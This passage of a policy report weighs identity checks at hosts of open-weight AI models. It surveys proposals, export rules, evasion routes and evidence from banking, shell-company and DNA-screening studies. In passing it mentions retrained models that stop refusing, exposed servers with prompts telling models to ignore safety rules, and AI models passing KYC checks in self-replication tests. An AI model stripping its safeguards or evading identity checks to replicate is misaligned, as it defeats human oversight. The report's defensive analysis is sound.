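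A thousand agent jobs, which might be enough for a serious hacking campaign, take about 7 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold to that level wouldn't help much. OpenRouter's traffic uses about 27,000 times that much computation every day, and most of it surely comes from ordinary businesses. The lower threshold would require identification from a company whose customer-service assistant handles a billion tokens, but not from somebody who asks one dangerous question.

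Any fixed number would also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Aubakirova and Midha reported in *State of AI* that OpenRouter had just passed a trillion tokens a day. Its traffic has grown about thirtyfold since then.

### What could trigger a check instead

A host could decide which customers to check based on the model, the customer's usage or the request itself. The table compares five possible triggers.

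| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capability | Everyone who uses a model above a set score | Harm done with small models |
| Volume | Spam operations, mass copying of a model's answers, long automated attacks | A single dangerous question |
| Altered weights | Customers who upload a model retrained to stop refusing | People who talk an unaltered model into answering |
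| Sensitive subject | Requests that are openly about pathogens or breaking into computers | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Tool use | Agents that run commands or search networks | Advice that a person carries out by hand |

For a managed host, the easiest trigger for identity checks is a model's capability, because the host knows which model it is running, while a firm that rents out GPUs often doesn't. Choosing the capability score that triggers a check is hard. A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the South Korean bank attacks, would also include most of the open models that people use for paid work. It would still miss LameHug, the malware used against Ukrainian officials, whose model is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

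Hosts can measure usage volume just as easily, but a threshold is hard to set because a small software company can easily run a thousand agent jobs in a month. Volume probably works better as a reason to review an existing account than as a condition for opening one.

Good evidence supports the altered-weights trigger: the altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect almost never refused a harmful prompt. But people also retrain models to write in a company's style or handle medical vocabulary, and a host can't tell these models from dangerous ones by inspecting the weights. It would have to test each upload with a set of harmful prompts, which is practical for a managed host but much harder for a GPU rental firm.

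The tool-use trigger may be hard to apply to agents because the host often doesn't run their tools. In the June 2026 intrusions that Hunt.io described, Claude Code ran the commands, so the company serving DeepSeek would only have received text and sent text back. A host could look for the list of tools that coding agents normally include in each request, but nearly every programmer who uses an agent would send one.

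Only the subject trigger depends on what the customer asks for, and the host has to examine the prompt or the answer to apply it. Export law already gives American hosts a reason to care about some answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Export Control* points out that the legal definition of controlled technology depends on the information, whether a person or a model produced it. A host that sends a foreigner detailed design data for a missile guidance system might therefore be exporting it, even if the model is free for anyone to download.

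Combining several triggers would probably work better than relying on any single one. A host could exempt small models, check the subject of requests only on models capable enough to add to what a user could already do, and use request volume and tool use to decide which accounts to review more closely.

### Know Your Scientist

Biologists have worked out the most complete schemes for checking people who use a model. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes asking whether the user can be trusted, because it is difficult to tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. Filters compare designs with known pathogens, so they can miss a threat that is truly new. The paper's three "tiers" are layers that apply to every user, unlike the levels in ordinary tiered access.

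1. A researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution. The institution confirms who the researcher is and vouches for the purpose. The host decides which institutions to trust, with stricter criteria for riskier models, and turns away anyone on government exclusion lists. An institution can also sponsor an outsider.
2. The host screens the model's outputs. If a researcher has declared work on influenza vaccines, a design resembling a viral protein is expected, and a reviewer would let the work continue. The same design from someone who declared a study of mitochondria would lead to questions.
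3. The host watches each account over time for a pattern that doesn't fit the declared research. A person, and not the software, decides whether to suspend the account.

An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse a tool could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of banned users so that someone banned from one service couldn't join another.

The scheme doesn't cover hosts of open models, although it would appeal to them because they could leave vetting to employers and universities. The paper says that open models bypass the scheme entirely, and that biological tools "must not be made open source" if it is to apply. It also doesn't claim that the scheme suits general language models. It justifies the burden on the grounds that people outside research have little reason to use a tool that can design dangerous pathogens, whereas large numbers of people use chatbots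 for legitimate purposes.

The second and third layers would be easier to extend to inference. A host of Kimi K3.1 Pro could screen answers and watch for patterns without tying each user to an institution, but it would have no declared purpose to compare them with.

### Checks by risk level

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) base the check on both the tool's risk and whether the user gets the whole model or only access through a host's interface (an API). They developed the framework from interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and from a workshop in September 2025.

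| Risk level of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would pass an automated check of an email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who needs a reason for access would also either speak to the host by phone or video or show a government identity document, and would give some evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer or host would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. These steps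 range from the email rung of the identification ladder described earlier to the vetted organisation at the top.

API users face a lighter check because the host can monitor how they use the tool, keep its safeguards in place and cut off their access. That reasoning fails once the weights are public, because a host can still monitor its own customers but can't stop someone else from running the model without safeguards. Under the NTI framework, a developer should openly release only tools at the lowest risk level, so an open model at level 3 or 4 would already breach it.

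The framework also covers only tools trained on biological data. A host could apply its levels to language models, but someone would first have to rate each model. Carter and Butchello cite a published rubric for rating biological tools, and they warn that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. A host with a hundred models from dozens of developers would find the assessments harder still, unless a government institute or an industry group published the ratings.

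### Access by subject

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes leaving most of a language model open to everyone and asking for identification only when a conversation reaches a restricted subject. This proposal is the closest to what a host of open models could use.

Wybitul's proposal covers questions that could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks them. The conversation alone can't reliably show who is asking, because a dishonest user can invent a respectable story. Experts would sort such subjects into categories and attach a check to each. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone could ask about basic facts, a question about gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and one about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. A user without the right credential would see which one was missing. When the filter couldn't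 clearly classify a question, the system could answer but keep a fuller record.

The checks would burden users, but perhaps not much. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at less than $2 per person, paid once, and gives Stripe Identity as an example of a suitable service. Stripe now owns OpenRouter, so at least one router's owner already sells the necessary check. Wybitul also estimated, from data on the use of Anthropic's models, that a badly tuned system demanding verification for everything related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. People may use open models differently, and requiring verification for computer security would affect many more requests, because so much of the traffic is programming.

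Wybitul's argument is strongest for requests that a model already refuses, because giving legitimate users the option of an identity check leaves them no worse off than before. The argument applies less well to an open model, which may already answer such requests. The host would first have to remove access to those answers, then restore it for users who identified themselves.

Wybitul suggests three ways to detect a restricted subject, but only a separate filter around the model suits an ordinary host running someone else's model. OpenRouter already does much the same to sort prompts by topic. The other two methods require changes to training. A developer could train separate models for different users, or put sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model and check the user's credentials whenever that part became active. The latter method is untested.

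### Export controls and liability for hosts

The remaining proposals start from national security law and would check a customer's country more than the customer's purpose. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the obvious candidates are the chips and the companies that run the models. Just Security's *Blanket Bans Software Exports Not Solution AI Arms Race* warns that controlling the weights themselves would force developers to check everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access.

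The two versions of the Remote Access Security Act, the pending bill on remote use of controlled items, differ in which cloud services they cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, so it would reach a Chinese company that rented bare machines but not one that used a ready-made service. The House text appears to cover software offered over the internet, which would include a model endpoint. IAPS recommends a middle course that adds managed services on which a customer can train, fine-tune or "operate" a model. Whether someone who sends prompts to a shared endpoint operates the model is open to dispute.

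The House text could also apply to open-weight models through the controlled chips they run on. Neither text sets up an identity check, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), carrying out the bill would probably require more KYC work. In the Senate version, the people of concern are governments, companies and others under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so a host would have no new reason to check a criminal in the United States.

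Meanwhile, the Commerce Department did not wait for Congress and on November 19, 2026 put into effect a rule on foreign data centres that sell computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting the chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also repealed the control on closed weights.

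"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, enough to run about 30 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This threshold measures chip capacity, while the earlier ones measured the size of a training run, so it could cover a host that ran open models for a large Chinese company, subject to the rule's exceptions. Such a host would have to find out who owned its biggest corporate customers. A person with a free account is not a company and would be far below the limit.

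A more drastic idea is to make hosts liable for the models they offer. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes reports that the Trump administration is considering an executive order that would do this to American companies hosting Chinese models. The administration is also reportedly considering putting Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot would alone do little to a host that had already downloaded Kimi, since the host supplies nothing to Moonshot. Liability would affect hosts directly, but the reports don't describe any identity check, and a host facing an open-ended risk might drop the models instead of examining its customers. If the order excused hosts that had taken reasonable care, KYC might become the usual way to show it.

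| Proposal | Whom it would check | Does it cover hosted open language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim; Heim and colleagues | Companies renting frontier-scale computing | No, though a very large host could itself be a customer |
| *Know Your Scientist* | Users of biological design tools | No |
| NTI framework | Users of biological tools, by risk level | No, but a host could borrow its levels |
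| Wybitul | Users who ask about restricted subjects | It could, if the host added a filter |
| Remote Access Security Act | Customers linked to certain countries | The House text could; the Senate text covers only rented infrastructure |
| November 2026 rule | Large companies linked to China and similar countries | Possibly, above about 760 H100s |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Nobody in particular | Yes, for Chinese models at American hosts |

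Only one proposal specifically addresses hosted open models, and it contains no identity check, although proposals with other targets include well-designed ones. Tech Policy Press's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk, but it would place those duties on developers.

### How the closed laboratories do it

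The makers of closed models already use tiered access. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the organisation shows a government identity document, and the same document can't verify another organisation for 90 days. The model's capability triggers the check, regardless of what the customer plans to use the model for.

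OpenAI added an identity check triggered by subject matter in February 2026, with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. People who do defensive security work can verify their identity, and a company can apply for a whole team. OpenAI's systems look for signs of risky security work and may send an unverified user's request to a less capable model. In April, OpenAI offered approved defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests.

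In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters that block requests suggesting high-risk security work. Through its new Cyber Verification Program, it invited professionals to apply for access for legitimate purposes, such as looking for vulnerabilities and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Anthropic took this idea further in June by splitting one model into the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

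These programmes show that a company can run such checks alongside a service for the general public. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's users never face the stricter checks. But security testers who complete them get answers that the laboratories would otherwise withhold, and no other company can supply the same models without the laboratories' agreement. A host of Kimi K3.1 Pro has no such advantage. If it blocked security questions until users identified themselves, they could look for another host that offered the same model without the check.

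Routers come closest to a similar scheme for open models. But OpenRouter's approval rule for red teaming relies mainly on honest people to come forward, whereas the laboratories use filters to find requests that need a check.

### Two requests through a tiered scheme

A router could combine parts of the proposals by asking for an email address for small models and a payment card for the strongest ones. It would require an identity document for advanced security work, plus proof of an employer and a project for work that involves attacking a live system. No host of open models is known to run a scheme like this.

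A programmer with a payment card on file sends Kimi K3.1 Pro a slow function and asks how to speed it up. The router checks the key and confirms that the account qualifies for the model. A filter classifies the prompt as ordinary programming, so the router forwards it to a host. A second filter checks the answer, and the programmer receives it without having shown a passport. The router records the time, the model and the number of tokens, as it would today.

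Next, a penetration tester asks the same model to check whether a flaw in a client's web server can be exploited and to write a demonstration. The filter classes this as an attack on a live system. The tester's account has only a card on file, so the router holds the request and returns a message listing the missing proof. The tester submits an identity document, and the employer confirms the job and supplies the client's written permission. A reviewer approves access for the length of the contract. The tester then resends the request and gets an answer.

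It makes sense for the router to check customers, because OpenRouter may choose a different host for each request, and a tester who had to satisfy every host separately would soon give up. The router could mark the request to show that the sender has passed the security check, and attach the kind of hashed identifier it already sends some hosts. The host would then know that it may answer, and could report abuse by that tester without learning their name.

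The tester's permission covers only one client, so the system still has to monitor what the tester does after approval. If the agent starts probing an unrelated bank, a reviewer should ask why. To make this possible, the router or host needs to keep some record of the tester's requests, at least for accounts with special access. With confidential inference, only a filter inside the protected machine could monitor the requests.

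The scheme will sometimes misclassify the programmer's request. Wybitul cites a figure that one of Anthropic's filters wrongly refused about 0.5% of harmless queries. At that rate, a programmer who sends 200 questions a day would face an unnecessary check about once a day. Agents make the problem harder because they break a job into many small requests, and most of those in the tester's job would look like ordinary programming. Assessing the job as a whole would work better, but the router would then have to link the requests and store what they were about.

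## Would identity checks at hosts stop or catch people who misuse models?

Identity checks at hosts would probably stop some casual misuse of the largest open-weight models. They would stop much less misuse by organised attackers, who can reach the same models in several other ways. Checks could also help investigators find people afterwards, provided the host can connect a harmful request to an account. Nobody seems to have tested any of this directly at hosts of open models, so the best evidence comes from measurements of the other ways to reach them and from other industries that have to check their customers.

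### Blocking, deterring and tracing

A host can block someone only if it has a reason to refuse them. Sanctions lists and lists of banned users provide one in a few cases, but most people who might misuse a model have a genuine passport and no history of abuse at any host. A document check that only confirms their name would let them in, and would mainly block people who have no document or won't show it. To block people who might misuse a model, the host would have to ask what they wanted it for and test the answer, as in the strictest level of checks described earlier.

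Identity checks can deter misuse even when the host doesn't recognise a user as dangerous. Someone who has shown a passport may decide against a crime because the police could now find them. The effect depends on the user. A teenager who wants to break into a school's computers has reason to worry about having their name on file, but APT28, the Russian group suspected of the LameHug attack, has little to fear from a record at an American host.

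To trace an attacker after the harm is done, investigators have to discover that the attacker used a model, find the host, match the activity to an account, and match the account to a person. An identity check improves only the last step. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds half the time. Investigators would get a name in one case out of 16, and a perfect identity check would raise that to one in eight. Perfect request logs would raise it by just as much, even without an identity check. If the host uses confidential inference, it may have no readable requests to match to an account, however carefully it checked the customer.

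### Ways round a check

People who don't want to identify themselves to a host can run the weights themselves, use a server somebody left open, use another person's key or account, or go to a host in another country. The models they can use vary greatly by route.

Even a business may lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), which compares AI agents on industrial maintenance problems, treats Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as too large for a plant's own hardware, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 as small enough. Customers can still run the largest models on rented GPUs, so identity checks at inference hosts would miss these customers unless the rental firms made them too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a model becomes much less accessible when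 companies stop serving it, even though existing copies keep circulating.

Many people who run a model on their own machine leave it reachable from the internet, often without realising, and anyone who finds it can send it prompts. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. All of them used Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models.

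Far fewer of these hosts are available at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while 13%, about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* gives a lower figure of about 10,600 exposed services. That count leaves out machines that offered more than 45 different services, because many of these machines were probably decoys meant to attract attackers.

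Most of these servers run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually in a 4-bit format. At 4 bits, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 8.4 GB by the estimate used earlier, one two-hundredth of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. An attacker who found such a server would get free computing and a stranger's IP address, but the model would be one that a decent home computer could run. That may be enough for spam or phishing, where volume matters more than skill. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules.

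Fishbein found that a smaller but more worrying group of the roughly 4,500 servers in Intezer's scan were gateways, which forward requests to commercial AI companies using the gateway owner's keys. One gateway listed 35 models from several companies. A stranger can use large models through an unprotected gateway at the owner's expense, and the requests appear to the AI company to come from the owner, whom it may already have checked. Fishbein considers open servers the most durable route for attackers, but rates their models 3 out of 5 for capability, below the free tiers at 4.

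A stolen key lets the thief use whatever its owner could, including the strongest open models, until somebody cancels it. Fishbein's team collected 647 different keys to AI services from files on VirusTotal and tested whether they still worked. Only three did, all for Google's closed Gemini models. About 11% of the keys were for Hugging Face, and none of those worked.

This result is encouraging only for keys that have been public for some time. Many of the files were old, and Fishbein suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically. A thief who takes a key from a programmer's computer can use it the same day. As with LameHug, the useful remedy is to cancel leaked keys quickly, and a host can also limit spending on each key.

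Identity rules usually bind only companies that a government can reach, which can leave out hosts abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares AI with the spyware trade, which dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so sellers set up subsidiaries where they could avoid the restrictions. Hosts of open-weight models wouldn't all have to move, since Moonshot already sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from Beijing.

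American AI companies don't officially offer their leading closed models in mainland China, but a large grey market resells access to them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises a report on it by the think tank ChinaTalk. Some businesses open accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers for sign-up checks or create false credentials, and some exploit people who provide their own biometric data. Claude tokens reportedly sell for as little as a tenth of the normal price. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of its findings remain unconfirmed.

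In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. In June, according to the Atlantic Council, it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account in the first case and 1,160 in the second, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. These are accusations by a competitor, but they suggest that a determined buyer can get thousands of accounts from a company that takes abuse seriously.

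Open models are cheap and easy to get directly, so people have less reason to buy access from a reseller. Yet the attacker in the South Korean bank case probably used one anyway, and stricter checks at hosts would let resellers sell a way around them. Buyers risk getting a worse model than advertised. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German laboratory, tested a proxy advertised as Gemini 2.5. It answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with nearly 84% for Gemini 2.5 through Google's own service. Some resellers also store their customers' requests and sell them, so a reseller may hold better evidence of a crime than the host does.

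| Route | Does it reach the strongest open models? | Measured scale |
|---|---|---|
| Running the weights | On rented GPUs, yes; on most home machines, no | No good count |
| Servers left open | Mostly small models; some gateways reach large ones | 175,108 over 293 days; about 10,600 after removing likely decoys |
| Stolen keys | Yes, if the owner's account does | 3 of 647 keys from public files still worked |
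| Hosts abroad | Yes | No good count |
| Resold access | Yes, but the buyer may get a weaker model | 24,000 and 25,000 fraudulent accounts alleged at Anthropic |

Some people would take the check under a false identity instead of avoiding it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, lists cases in which AI-generated documents got past automated KYC checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions passing KYC checks as one example of the skills involved in self-replication. The best models' success rate on 11 simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025, the newest result, but the report gives no separate score for passing KYC checks.

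### Shell companies

The best experiment on customer checks concerns shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and which criminals use to hide who owns money. International rules require governments to make sure the authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice, the firms that set up and sell companies have to identify their customers.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 enquiries in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality, and normally asked which identity documents the firm required. The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the control version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In another, the consultant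 worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. A third profile was meant to suggest terrorist financing, and other versions cited the international rules or offered extra money for secrecy.

In 48% of replies, firms failed to ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity document at all. Many firms never answered, so a customer would have had to approach an average of about 12 firms in the international sample before one offered an untraceable company. American firms did worse than most when they replied, with 41.5% asking for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

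Firms also paid little attention to who was asking. In the international sample, 8.7% of the control emails produced an offer without documents, compared with 8.9% of those from the procurement consultant and 5.4% of those from the terrorist-financing profile. Reminding firms of the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, and offering to pay extra cut the share that demanded certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. In a companion experiment with 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in the mostly rich countries of the OECD followed the rules less often than firms in tax havens.

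Ten years of stricter rules seem to have brought little improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021. The share of enquiries that produced an offer without documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. However, refusals also rose, and the researchers warn that the small decline in compliance may not be real because they contacted a different pool of firms.

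The comparison with hosts is fairly close because both kinds of business sell a cheap product over the internet to strangers in other countries, and both lose customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. The experiment also shows that a rule may have little effect if nobody enforces it. Several countries that licensed and inspected their firms had near-perfect records in the original study, so the poor overall result doesn't mean that checks can't work.

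A person at each firm had to read the email and decide what to ask for, whereas a host's software can demand the same document from every customer, so compliance might be much better among hosts that adopted a check. But the researchers measured only whether sellers asked for documents, not whether criminals gave up after meeting a strict seller. Someone looking for a lenient host could also try a dozen in an afternoon, without waiting for replies.

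### Banks and DNA suppliers

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, with disappointing results. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), this figure is the roughly $3 billion that authorities intercept each year divided by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (2026), El Khoury, a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, writes that governments and companies have invested heavily in these systems with limited results, and that illicit finance still amounts to roughly 2 to 5% of the world economy.

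The 0.1% figure shouldn't be applied to AI. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* describes the data behind it as poorly validated. Money recovered is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out crimes that people decided not to attempt and convictions that relied on bank records. A host has no stolen money to recover, so its results would need a different measure.

Identity checks in finance have disappointed partly because of how they were carried out. Findley and colleagues quote the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, complaining in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took a "tick-box approach", making sure that forms were in order but paying too little attention to the actual risks. A host could easily do the same by storing passport scans without checking what the accounts were doing.

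Companies that make synthetic DNA to order face a problem more like an AI host's, because they have to judge both the customer and the request. Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of these companies, and 36 shipped them. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), the orders were placed on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, for delivery to an office without a laboratory. Only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

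The companies that shipped the DNA fragments included 12 of the 13 members of an industry consortium whose members have agreed to screen orders. Esvelt stresses in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that getting the fragments was surprisingly easy, even from suppliers that check for dangerous sequences. Part of the problem was that no supplier could see what the others were sending. Model hosts can't see the requests other hosts receive either, though a router's operator could see all the requests that passed through it.

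DNA screening should be easier to enforce than checks on AI users, because DNA needs a delivery address and a laboratory, and a small number of companies and countries supply most complex orders. Users anywhere in the world can get a model's answer in seconds. If customer checks often fail to stop DNA buyers who have no laboratory and give an office address, hosts can't expect asking for a passport and a stated purpose to work well unless somebody examines both.

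### How much misuse might a check stop?

A simple calculation shows how these weaknesses combine. The share of would-be misusers that a check stops is:

share who rely on hosts × share of those the check blocks × share of those who do not switch to another route

Suppose 60% of people who misuse models rely on hosts, the check blocks half of them, and 30% of those blocked give up. The check then stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, of all people who misuse models. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The next table changes one of them at a time.

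| Assumption | Calculation | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Only 30% rely on hosts | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 4.5% |
| 90% rely on hosts | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 13.5% |
| The check blocks only 20% | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 3.6% |
| The check blocks 90% | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 16.2% |
| Only 10% give up | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 3% |
| 70% give up | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 21% |

Even a check that blocked everyone would stop only 18% of misusers if the share who rely on hosts and the share who give up stayed the same. The share who rely on hosts is probably well above 60% for the largest models, because the alternatives are expensive, and may be close to zero for small models. The share who give up is the hardest to estimate, since none of the evidence from other industries measures it.

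The share of people who give up after being turned away depends on how many hosts run checks. If only one host checked passports, almost everyone it turned away could use a competitor, and very few would give up. If nearly all hosts did, including those abroad, some people would run out of easy options. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* makes a similar point about DNA, estimating that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen their orders before the risk falls meaningfully.

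An average can also hide large differences between kinds of users. Suppose nine out of ten would-be misusers are unskilled. If 90% of them rely on hosts, the check blocks 70% of those, and 60% of the people it blocks give up, then it stops 38% of the unskilled. The remaining tenth are professionals. If 40% of them rely on hosts, the check blocks 30% of those, and 5% of the people it blocks give up, then it stops 0.6% of the professionals. Altogether, the check stops 34% of would-be misusers. But if the professionals would have done nine tenths of the harm, it prevents only about 4% of the harm.

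### The case for checks anyway

Supporters of checks can accept most of this. A small obstacle can be useful without stopping everyone, and the people it stops are likely to be acting on impulse or without much skill. Someone angry with a former employer may not bother to find a reseller. A more capable model also makes such people more dangerous, because it supplies skills they lack. The 38% in the example therefore has some value, even if checks barely affect professionals. Its value depends on whether unskilled users can do serious damage with the strongest open models, and the attacks documented so far give little evidence either way.

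Supporters can also point out that the biggest models are hard for people to run on their own. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy argues that restrictions on open models can still have an effect after the weights are public, because users have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud, and American law can reach both. He was defending a ban on models that fail safety tests, but the argument applies equally to identity checks. He sees offshore companies as the main gap and suggests cooperating with China to close it. The need for China's cooperation is a serious condition because the strongest open models come from there.

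A delay can be valuable too. AISI argues that safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and common. For open models, the buffer would be short, since models small enough to run on a home machine catch up within about a year. A check at hosts would also delay only people who couldn't find another route in the meantime. Still, a few months might be enough for a bank to fix the weaknesses a new model can find.

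Partial checks could be more effective if attackers don't know where they apply. IFP argues that DNA screening can deter criminals without covering every supplier, as long as the criminals can't tell which suppliers screen. This works less well for identity documents, because anyone can see what a sign-up page asks for. It could work for monitoring and for the later checks in a tiered scheme, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance how far an account would get.

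Verified identity also makes a ban last longer. Someone banned from an email-only account may be back with a new one ten minutes later, while someone banned under a verified passport has to get or buy another person's document. That is a considerable nuisance for an individual but an ordinary expense for a business that already controls 25,000 accounts, so the host has to find such groups by comparing how the accounts behave.

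Identity checks are probably most useful for investigations. A correct name can replace months of work with a single request for records, and even a false one can lead investigators to whoever sold the identity. But the name has to belong to the person who sent the prompt, not to a reseller in between. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends applying "Know Your Vendor" and ownership-disclosure rules to the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. In the South Korean case, such rules would have helped only if they had covered the suspected reseller and the reseller had kept honest records.

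## What would identity checks cost honest users and small hosts, and can the cost be lowered?

An identity check applies to every customer, so honest users would bear most of the burden. They would lose some privacy, and a few couldn't use the service. Hosts would have to pay for the checks and protect the identity documents they collect. Cryptography can let a host limit some abuse without learning customers' names, but investigators would then learn much less than they would from an ordinary identity check.

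### Asking under one's own name

People ask language models about illnesses, debts, legal trouble and whether to leave a partner. Some wouldn't ask if the host had a copy of their passport. Customers who already pay by card would lose the least anonymity, since a bank knows who they are, and those who now give only an email address would lose the most.

Users have some reason to expect that a person might read what they type. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contained sensitive personal information. ChatGPT is a closed service, but anyone hosting open models could do the same unless their terms or the law prevented it. Nobody seems to have measured how many questions people would stop asking if hosts required a name.

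### Two million planted secrets

The best evidence on how well hosts protect prompts comes from a test that HD Moore ran at the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login keys, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Nobody had an honest reason to use the keys, so any attempt to log in with one showed that somebody had read the prompt containing it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported break-ins at three hosts.

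*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. They tried some of the planted keys within hours, and the keys eventually turned up in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. On November 1 the same attackers began using ARTEX, the tool used in the South Korean bank attacks, but ARTEX had been publicly available, so this doesn't show that the two campaigns are connected.

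Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that Dragos also tested a marketplace that sends each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. Any reseller could switch on logging and keep the prompts. The resellers that the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections who were trying the planted logins by hand. At one Chinese AI laboratory, automated systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", a setting meant to keep prompts away from hosts that routinely store them.

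A security measure can itself cause a leak. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open models, admitted on November 24 that its security monitoring had copied and stored links from some requests, including some marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

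OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company disconnected three hosts and removed zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The researchers found no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its hosts, and an endpoint that lost its status must pass a review to regain it.

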